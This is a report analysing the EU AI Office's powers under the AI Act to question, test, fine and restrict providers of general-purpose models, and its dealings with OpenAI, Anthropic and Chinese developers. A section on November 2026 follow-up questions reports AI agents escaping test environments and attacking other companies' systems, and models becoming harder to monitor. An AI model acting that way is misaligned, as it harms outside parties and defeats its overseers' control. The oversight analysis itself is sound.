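The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did. The Commission must demand access through a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could formally comply while providing a connection too slow for testers to get enough results.

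The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- an API or internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This goes beyond full white-box access, because even someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can't reach the hosting infrastructure or the internal tools the developer's engineers use.

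The implementing regulation doesn't mention a helpful-only version, but the Commission could probably still get one if the provider's employees can use it. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. In a test of whether the model can explain how to make explosives, a classifier that blocks every question about them would be such a constraint, and a low limit on queries might be one too. The Commission would find it harder to use this rule to make a provider train a helpful-only version that it doesn't have.

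A demand covers only the "model concerned", so the dispute over whether the Act applies to unreleased models also affects what officials can demand under Article 92. Officials who have employee-level access to a model that Europeans can already use aren't thereby entitled to examine its successor.

The Commission can tell the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions could train the model to do well on them, or to refuse only those requests. The draft rules would have let the Commission require a provider to "disable and remove" its logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text mentions only disabling them.

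Officials would find it hard to check that a provider has obeyed this order on its own servers. They could inspect the hosting infrastructure if they have asked for access to it and know what to look for. Obtaining the weights and running the model on the Commission's own computers would be safer, though expensive.

The AI Office is still working out how to use such extensive access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The open questions include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see models that the company uses only internally, and when the company could delay publication of their findings. The answers would also be useful for compulsory evaluations under Article 92,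 although the workshop is not specifically about that article.

It is unknown whether the AI Office has begun any evaluation under Article 92. All the formal steps made public by late November 2026 were requests for information.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. It may need to, because the AI Office is, according to Christoph, significantly under-resourced for its mandate, though he says qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended in a report that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

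Under the implementing regulation, the Commission normally appoints experts after a public call for applications, and it can keep a standing list to choose from later. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the provider of the model under test. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one during at least the 12 months before the evaluation. So if the Commission sent an evaluator with a recent OpenAI contract to test a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek could reasonably object.

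These are factors for the Commission to weigh, and a recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A strict ban could exclude many of the best candidates, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often got it by working with the companies that make them.

Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep business secrets confidential. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. These checks are important when an expert may handle a closed model's weights, because a thief could copy the weights in minutes and use them without paying to train the model.

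A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert fails to keep information secure or if a change in circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt.

Separate rules apply to the external evaluators whom providers of systemic-risk models hire to meet their duties under Article 55. The AI Office is developing a system to score these evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These evaluators send their reports first to the provider that hired them, while an expert appointed under Article 92 works for the Commission.

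### Measures, including emergency ones

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can request from a provider, whether or not it has evaluated the model. It can tell the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. It can tell the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

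The word "request" is misleading, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure. Oddly, the first kind of measure on the list doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a provider of a systemic-risk model has done a poor risk assessment, the Commission can fine it for the breach, but it has to evaluate the model before it can order specific safety improvements as a risk-reduction measure.

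A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without a finding that they broke the law. A settlement could get the AI Office faster results than a fine that the provider contests for years, but the promises could be vague.

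The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures by decision before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the law.

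Interim measures are a strong power, but their legal basis is somewhat uncertain. Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention them. The Act authorised the Commission to write a regulation on arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining procedures, and the Commission created interim measures in that regulation. A provider could argue that an order to stop selling a model is much more than a procedural arrangement.

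The Commission's best defense of an interim measure is probably that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and an interim measure only does so sooner. This argument would also help it impose penalties, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not separately list ignoring an interim measure.

### The maximum fine for refusing access

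Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for a provider that refuses to let the Commission test its model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, and 3% or €15 million for other breaches. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), Stan and Mondaq give only the maximum of 3% or €15 million.

The text of the Act settles the matter. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one ceiling, 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to all four kinds of breach:

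- infringing the Act's rules
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph's lower figures may come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. According to Mondaq, Article 99(5) sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some AI systems. That rule does not apply to a provider that refuses access to its general-purpose model.

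The ceiling for a provider with annual turnover T is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Below that turnover, the fixed amount is higher, so it sets the ceiling.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
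| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |

A start-up with €200 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of up to €15 million, not €6 million. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a page by a compliance vendor, lists a rule that small companies and start-ups face the lower of the two amounts. That rule is in Article 99, and Article 101 has no equivalent.

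These are maximums. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, and it must keep the fine proportionate. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A flat refusal to give access would normally be intentional.

The maximum fine for a large company, 3% of turnover, is fairly low by EU standards. Christoph points out that the maximum is 4% under the EU's data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. He calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Still, a company determined to keep a model away from inspectors could decide that the fine was worth paying.

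Regulators often deal with that problem through periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day that a company refuses to comply. The Commission's power to impose them here is doubtful. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules on calculating the amount, as does the implementing regulation in its time limits, but the sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to penalise providers covers only fines. If a provider kept refusing, the Commission might have to bring a new case and impose another fine.

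### The provider's rights and the courts

The Commission can use all the powers in Articles 91 to 93 before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. To impose one, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft that Digital Watch described. The provider can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline.

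The response may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, and must be in an official EU language. Supporting documents in another language need a translation. Twenty-one days could be very little time for a Chinese company with thousands of pages of internal records in Chinese.

The provider can see the evidence only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the provider can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for confidential internal documents of the Commission and bodies such as the scientific panel. These advisers are not allowed to share what they read with the provider's staff. The provider's own engineers might therefore never see some of the material, and it would have to rely on outside experts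 to spot any flaws in the tests described there.

Providers' own secrets get similar protection. Before disclosing something a company claims is confidential, the Commission must tell the company, which has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation, or after the violation stops if it was continuous. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A developer that ignored the AI Office while doing no business in Europe could still face a fine if it opened an office there several years later.

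The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fines. In an ordinary review, EU judges ask whether a decision was lawful and annul it if it wasn't. For these fines, they can also replace the Commission's figure with their own. They can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals could in theory end up with a larger one.

Under the EU treaties, a provider can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision addressed to it, without waiting to be fined. This would include a decision demanding access to its model or an interim ban on selling the model. Bringing the case does not suspend the decision, although a judge can order a suspension while the case is pending. A simple request for information is harder to challenge, because a court may not regard it as a binding decision.

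## Which developers has the EU AI Office questioned so far?

Between August and early December 2026, the AI Office sent formal questions to about 30 AI companies. The European Commission has confirmed only two by name, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also confirmed that several Chinese companies received requests, but has not named them. It is therefore unknown whether Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu has received one.

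### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler and to *AI Round-Up August 2026* (Wright, 2026). Mondaq gives August 29, but that can't be right because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had already used its new powers that week. August 29 was also a Saturday.

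The Commission sent one set of questions, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that it was mainly about how developers use cybersecurity and physical protection to prevent humans or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

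The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Virkkunen said models are now so advanced that evaluators need a great deal of expertise and enough time, and evaluators make the same complaint.

The questions made public so far are mostly about the developer's procedures, and none is a request for access to a model. Even if the answers were complete and honest, officials would therefore learn more about how carefully a company tests its models than about what those models can do.

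The other set of letters was about copyright and training data. The Commission told recipients to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply the summary of training content that the Act requires. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these letters went to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright.

Published counts of the recipients differ. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies got the safety set and about 20 got the copyright set. Euractiv and Mondaq both say that more than 30 companies got the copyright set alone. Rhein-Zeitung (2026), in a report from the German news agency dpa, and the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered* both give more than 30 as the total for the two sets.

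The simplest explanation is that 30 is the total and that the early reports mistakenly gave it as the number of companies asked about copyright. Alternatively, all 30 may have received the copyright questions, and 10 of them the safety questions as well. Mätzler's account gives this second explanation some support, because he describes the safety questions, under Article 55, as additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models. On either explanation, the AI Office wrote to about 30 companies and sent safety questions to about 10 of them.

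### Did the recipients have to answer?

The developers probably had to reply, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information", because the Act makes replies to such requests optional only for AI systems. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had already told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026. The dpa report also describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding.

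In practice, a company may risk little by ignoring the first letter. Euractiv writes that the Commission can then send a new request, and that the company could be fined if it ignores that one too. This seems to describe how the Commission intends to proceed, since the Act would allow a fine sooner.

### The unnamed Chinese companies

Neither TVN24 nor Rhein-Zeitung reports which set of questions the Chinese companies received. If a company received only the copyright set, the AI Office has asked it about its training data but, as far as is publicly known, not about whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

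There are some reasons to guess that most of the Chinese recipients got the copyright set. It went to companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions, and a developer with weak ties to the EU is more likely than most to have done either. The duty to publish a summary also applies to open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold, so the AI Office could send these questions to any of the four Chinese developers without first working out how much computation they had used. Finally, only about 10 companies received the safety set. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost certainly among them, and Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft are obvious candidates for the rest.

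On the other hand, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, so it would make sense for the AI Office to send Moonshot the safety questions. A request has to relate to the provider's compliance with the Act, so if the AI Office did ask a Chinese company about its safety duties, it presumably believes that at least one of the company's models carries systemic risk. That belief would be more informative than the letter itself, but the Commission has not disclosed enough to show whether the AI Office asked such questions.

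DeepSeek is the company people are most likely to assume was on the list. The AI Office is closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns such as government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) also gives DeepSeek as an example of a company that new AI Office staff would monitor.

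But officials can monitor DeepSeek without contacting it, for instance by reading its technical papers and downloading its weights. Neither article is evidence of a formal request, so for now we can say only that the law applies to DeepSeek on paper.

It is also unknown whether any Chinese company has replied. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the initial request and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. Taken literally, that includes any Chinese company that received the safety set, because she was describing the questions to "the largest companies" about outside testing and monitoring. But she may have been speaking loosely, and ECO reports no comment from her on the copyright set or on Chinese companies. The Commission has not published the list of recipients, so outsiders wouldn't know if one of them had not replied.

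### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 6, 2026, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Virkkunen revealed this to four journalists in Lisbon a few days later. She said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give it an overall picture. It therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, and which models were responsible.

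According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices since the incidents. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that incidents had also occurred at other companies, which she did not name.

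This is a bad sign for the supervision of developers with weak ties to the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, and in September the Commission was in close contact with them about testing their models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If officials had to learn of some incidents from the news even so, they would probably learn even less about an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. They would depend on the developer to report it or on a victim to trace the attack to the right company. The AI Office may, however, have had no known Chinese incident to ask about.

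### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one, xAI, that had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

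| Developer | Code of Practice, September 2026 | Formal request from the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed in full | Unknown |
| xAI | Signed Safety and Security only | Unknown |
| Meta | Declined to sign | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Unknown; several Chinese companies received one |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | Unknown; several Chinese companies received one |
| Moonshot | Not on the list | Unknown; several Chinese companies received one |
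| Zhipu | Not on the list | Unknown; several Chinese companies received one |

Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral in August whether the Commission had contacted them, and neither replied immediately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can sign at any time, and the Commission warns that new signatories may not appear on its list straight away.

Refusing to sign the Code does not change a company's legal duties or the AI Office's powers over it. Meta has the same duties as Google, which signed. Google can show that it has met them by pointing to the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate, while Meta has to come up with its own methods and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough.

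Meta can also expect more attention from the regulator because it declined to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission likewise warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for access to their models. Signatories also have a regular channel to their supervisors through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Declining to sign therefore does not protect Meta from an evaluation and, if anything, makes one more likely.

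xAI objected to different parts of the Code. In July 2025 it accepted that one portion promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

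xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers managing systemic risks and is the useful one for a government that wants to test models. On paper, xAI has therefore committed itself to more than Meta has, although both are often described as holdouts. The AI Office's copyright questions were about the part of the law where xAI rejected the Code, so xAI would have been an obvious company to ask if it had not published its training summary.

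OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, yet each has received at least two formal requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with some of them. This suggests that contact with officials may do more than signing the Code to spare a company a formal request. It did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic, probably because of their well-publicised incidents.

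The EU has another, similarly named code, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, which covers labelling. It had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, according to Verdict. A developer that has signed only the labelling code has made no commitment about dangerous capabilities or outside testing.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office has few people to carry out evaluations. The unit responsible had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure, saying that more than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus staff worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. She said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

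McNeil reported on July 31 that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If these were all new staff, the total would be between 70 and 80. But 38 is close to the existing team's size of 36, so McNeil may have been describing that team. Either total is far below the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

Pay has made it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, plus the tax advantages of EU employment, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. At the time, the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, Abate, a computer science professor, has since become lead scientific adviser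 and will support the office's testing and evaluation of models.

The 60 experts on the scientific panel can help, but they don't replace a permanent team of testers. Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

The Commission also needs secure environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, and it was still building them in September 2026, according to etailment. Virkkunen had announced in July that the EU would invite bids to expand its evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have the added capacity running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

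### No known evaluation so far

As of early December 2026, the AI Office is not known to have begun an Article 92 evaluation of any model, Chinese or otherwise. It could have begun one without announcing it, but in November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step after requests for information.

Before August, the Commission could only ask for access to closed models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Pisonero Hernández reports. The Commission can now demand access to a model on the EU market, but it has not announced any such demand.

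Some campaigners think the AI Office should already have gone further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about training compute.

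They are right about the weakness, and it is worst for closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose developers have little contact with Brussels. If Alibaba told the AI Office that it had trained the model with fewer than 10^25 operations, officials could test the model as customers and judge whether its performance made that figure plausible, but they would need Alibaba's training records to check the figure itself.

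## What can the EU do if a foreign developer refuses?

Suppose a Chinese developer sells access to a closed model through an API that runs on servers in China. It has some European customers, but no office, staff or assets in the EU. The Commission sends it a decision demanding access to the model, and the developer does not reply by the deadline.

The Commission can then fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and tell it to withdraw the model from the EU. Both decisions would be valid, but the developer could ignore them as it did the first. To enforce them, the EU needs someone or something on its own territory to act against.

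An authorised representative is of limited help when a foreign developer refuses. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers but not their representatives. Under Article 54, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and inform the AI Office. A continued refusal could therefore leave officials without their only contact in Europe.

### Collecting the fine

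Collecting a fine is simple inside the EU. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision fining a company is enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the Commission can then collect under that country's ordinary rules for civil debts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend enforcement.

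The Commission could try to seize a bank account, office equipment or a stake in a subsidiary. It could also claim money that European customers owe the developer, so even a company with no European property may have something to seize. These debts could be small, though. If European customers pay the developer €4 million a year in monthly bills, they owe it about €330,000 at any one time, or roughly 2% of a €15 million fine. After the first claim, the developer would presumably ask customers to pay in advance.

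To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court's help. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines and tax claims, and the uniform statute that many US states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign civil judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a Commission fine is an administrative penalty. Chinese courts can also refuse recognition if it would harm China's sovereignty or public interest. A court in Beijing seems very unlikely to make Moonshot pay a fine for refusing foreign officials access to its model.

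No provider is known to have refused an access decision under the AI Act, so the EU's options for responding are untested. But European data protection regulators have years of experience with foreign companies that ignore them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles the AI Act in the relevant ways. It covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, it generally requires those companies to appoint a representative, and it allows large fines.

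| Case | Legal basis | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, several European countries, from 2021 | GDPR fines and orders | Fines unpaid in late 2025; result of an Austrian criminal complaint unknown |
| DeepSeek in Italy, January 2025 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f), which allows a ban on processing data | Investigation opened; result unknown |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, February to April 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | App back in stores from April 2025; any later action unknown |
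| DeepSeek in Germany, May 2025 onwards | GDPR Article 46(1) and a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act | Apple and Google refused to block the app; result of a planned complaint unknown |

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI is a New York company that collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European regulators have fined it about €100 million, according to PPC Land. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company did not contest most of the decisions and has not paid. It appealed only in the United Kingdom, where the case was still pending.

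The best example is the Dutch regulator's €30.5 million fine on Clearview AI, announced in September 2024. The regulator also issued four orders to end continuing violations, each backed by a further penalty, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. One violation was that Clearview had no representative in the EU. Austria's regulator had already told it to appoint one in May 2023, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

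Clearview never objected to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). So far, the decision does seem to be unenforceable.

The Dutch regulator also tried to put pressure on Clearview through its customers. Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it of heavy fines. But Clearview had said in 2021 that it had never had a contract with an EU customer (Meyer, 2021), so by its own account it had no European sales for the ban to stop. Sweden's regulator had found that Swedish police used the app illegally, so Clearview had users in the EU even if it had no contracts there.

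In the latest attempt, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives on October 28, 2025, under Section 63 of Austria's data protection law. noyb argued that the executives could face personal liability and even jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The group blames Clearview's disregard of European fines and bans on a lack of enforcement. A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and it is unknown whether they have charged anyone.

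The AI Act penalizes providers of general-purpose models by fining them, so the AI Office cannot threaten their executives with criminal prosecution. An executive who travels to the EU might take a criminal case more seriously than an unpaid fine.

Clearview is a fairly close match for the hypothetical developer. Regulators wanted it to delete data held on servers outside Europe, and only Clearview could do that. Similarly, the AI Office would want access to a closed model, and only the developer could provide it. The main difference is that the developer, unlike Clearview, has European customers to lose.

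### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide within days. On January 28 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

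The Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, rejected DeepSeek's claim that it had never entered the Italian market. It found that the app had been removed from Apple's and Google's stores, but that people could still reach the service through its website and existing users could still log in. DeepSeek was therefore offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. On January 30 the Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It also found that they had failed to cooperate and had not appointed an EU representative.

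The order warned of criminal penalties and fines for disobeying it, and the Garante opened a full investigation the same day, according to its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The result of that investigation is unknown, as is whether DeepSeek challenged the order in an Italian court within the 60 days allowed.

A developer could try the same defence against the AI Office by claiming that it never placed its model on the EU market. DeepSeek's version would probably fail under the AI Act too, because keeping a website available to Europeans does not clearly exclude Europe.

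But the Garante won the argument about jurisdiction without getting the answers about data it had first asked for. It called DeepSeek's reply entirely unsatisfactory and issued an order against the company in China. The app had disappeared from the Italian stores within two days of the Garante's first letter, which suggests that DeepSeek found it easier to leave than to explain itself.

The AI Office could end up in the same position. If it demands access to a model and the developer leaves the European market, fewer Europeans will use the model, which may have some benefit. But officials will still not know whether the model can help someone attack a European power grid, and an attacker outside Europe can keep using it.

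### App stores and model hosts

When a developer is out of reach, a regulator can turn to the companies that deliver its product. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried this with DeepSeek. On May 6, 2025, her office asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or remove its app from German app stores. The office's legal complaint was that the EU has never recognised China's data protection as adequate and that DeepSeek had not shown it protected the data in another way.

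DeepSeek did none of these things. On June 27 the office reported the app as illegal content to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the two app stores, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). The office used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a hosting service of illegal content.

Apple and Google both refused, even though they have far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* says the office planned to file a complaint with the two companies under Article 20 of the same law, and might then pursue out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21.

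*Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a report on a German technology site, asks whether there is a double standard, since Apple has often been quick to remove apps in China when the authorities asked. A likely explanation is that Berlin's request was not binding. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an article by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who points out that an Article 16 notice only makes the platform aware of an allegation. The platform then has to judge whether the app is illegal.

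Christakis also thinks the allegation was weak. Under EU regulators' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from European users has not made a "transfer" under the GDPR, so Berlin may have accused DeepSeek of breaking the wrong rule. He would use the Digital Services Act only against companies that refuse to cooperate and have no EU base, and would do so through a binding order of the kind described in Article 9, which the company can challenge in court.

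That would be a better tool, but Article 9 mainly sets out what such an order must contain. An authority still needs the power to issue one under another law. For a chatbot, that power could probably come from the EU's general rules on product safety checks (Regulation 2019/1020), which the AI Act applies to AI systems. These rules let authorities order online services to restrict access to a product page as a last resort against a serious risk.

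It is much less clear that the same rules cover a model on its own, whether the developer sells it through an API or uploads its weights to a repository. The Commission's power to withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act applies to the model's provider, not to a repository's operator. The Commission could still ask the operator to take the model down, and might well succeed. Hugging Face, the best-known repository, has an office in Paris and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with European regulators. Alibaba, which runs its own repository, ModelScope, would be harder to persuade.

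An order to an app store also does little to help a government test a model. If Apple removes DeepSeek's app, it has no obligation to show officials how the model works, and it could not do so anyway.

### Customers in Europe

The hypothetical developer's European customers are the best remaining source of pressure. The most drastic step would be to stop them from using the model, as the Dutch regulator tried to do with Clearview. But building a product on a model whose developer has refused an inspection is not in itself an offence under the AI Act, whereas a company that uses an illegal face database can itself break the GDPR by handling people's data.

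The pressure would therefore be mostly commercial. A large European manufacturer would hesitate to design a product around a model that the Commission might order off the market. The developer could lose contracts over even a public warning, and public bodies could stop buying products that use its models.

The developer might respond by formally excluding Europe from its next release. The Act would then no longer apply to the developer, and any European firm that built on the model anyway would take over the developer's legal duties.

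A refusal by Alibaba would be easier to punish than one by the hypothetical developer, because Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, runs data centres in Germany and owns the shopping site AliExpress. It has assets the Commission could seize and a partnership with Siemens to protect, and the 3% ceiling applies to a very large turnover. Alibaba's lawyers would probably advise the company to answer an access decision for Qwen4-Max.

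### Why nobody can recall open weights

If the developer has published its model's weights, a withdrawal order can achieve even less. The developer can delete its own repository page, close its API and stop publishing updates, but it can't disable or delete copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies run without contacting the developer, and it has no list of who has them.

The licence usually doesn't help either. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model. If DeepSeek deleted the original, someone else could upload it again without infringing DeepSeek's rights.

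To enforce a withdrawal, a repository could look for exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the file changes its fingerprint. People routinely fine-tune models or compress them to fit on cheaper hardware, so many of the copies in circulation would not match.

The Berlin commissioner's annual report describes a similar problem with personal data. Removing a fact about someone from a trained model may require deleting or retraining the whole model and, after publication, every copy of it. The commissioner's office therefore insists that companies respect objections to the use of personal data before training begins. The same logic applies to dangerous capabilities, because a regulator has much more influence over an open-weight model before its release than after. However, the AI Office's powers are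 most in dispute before release.

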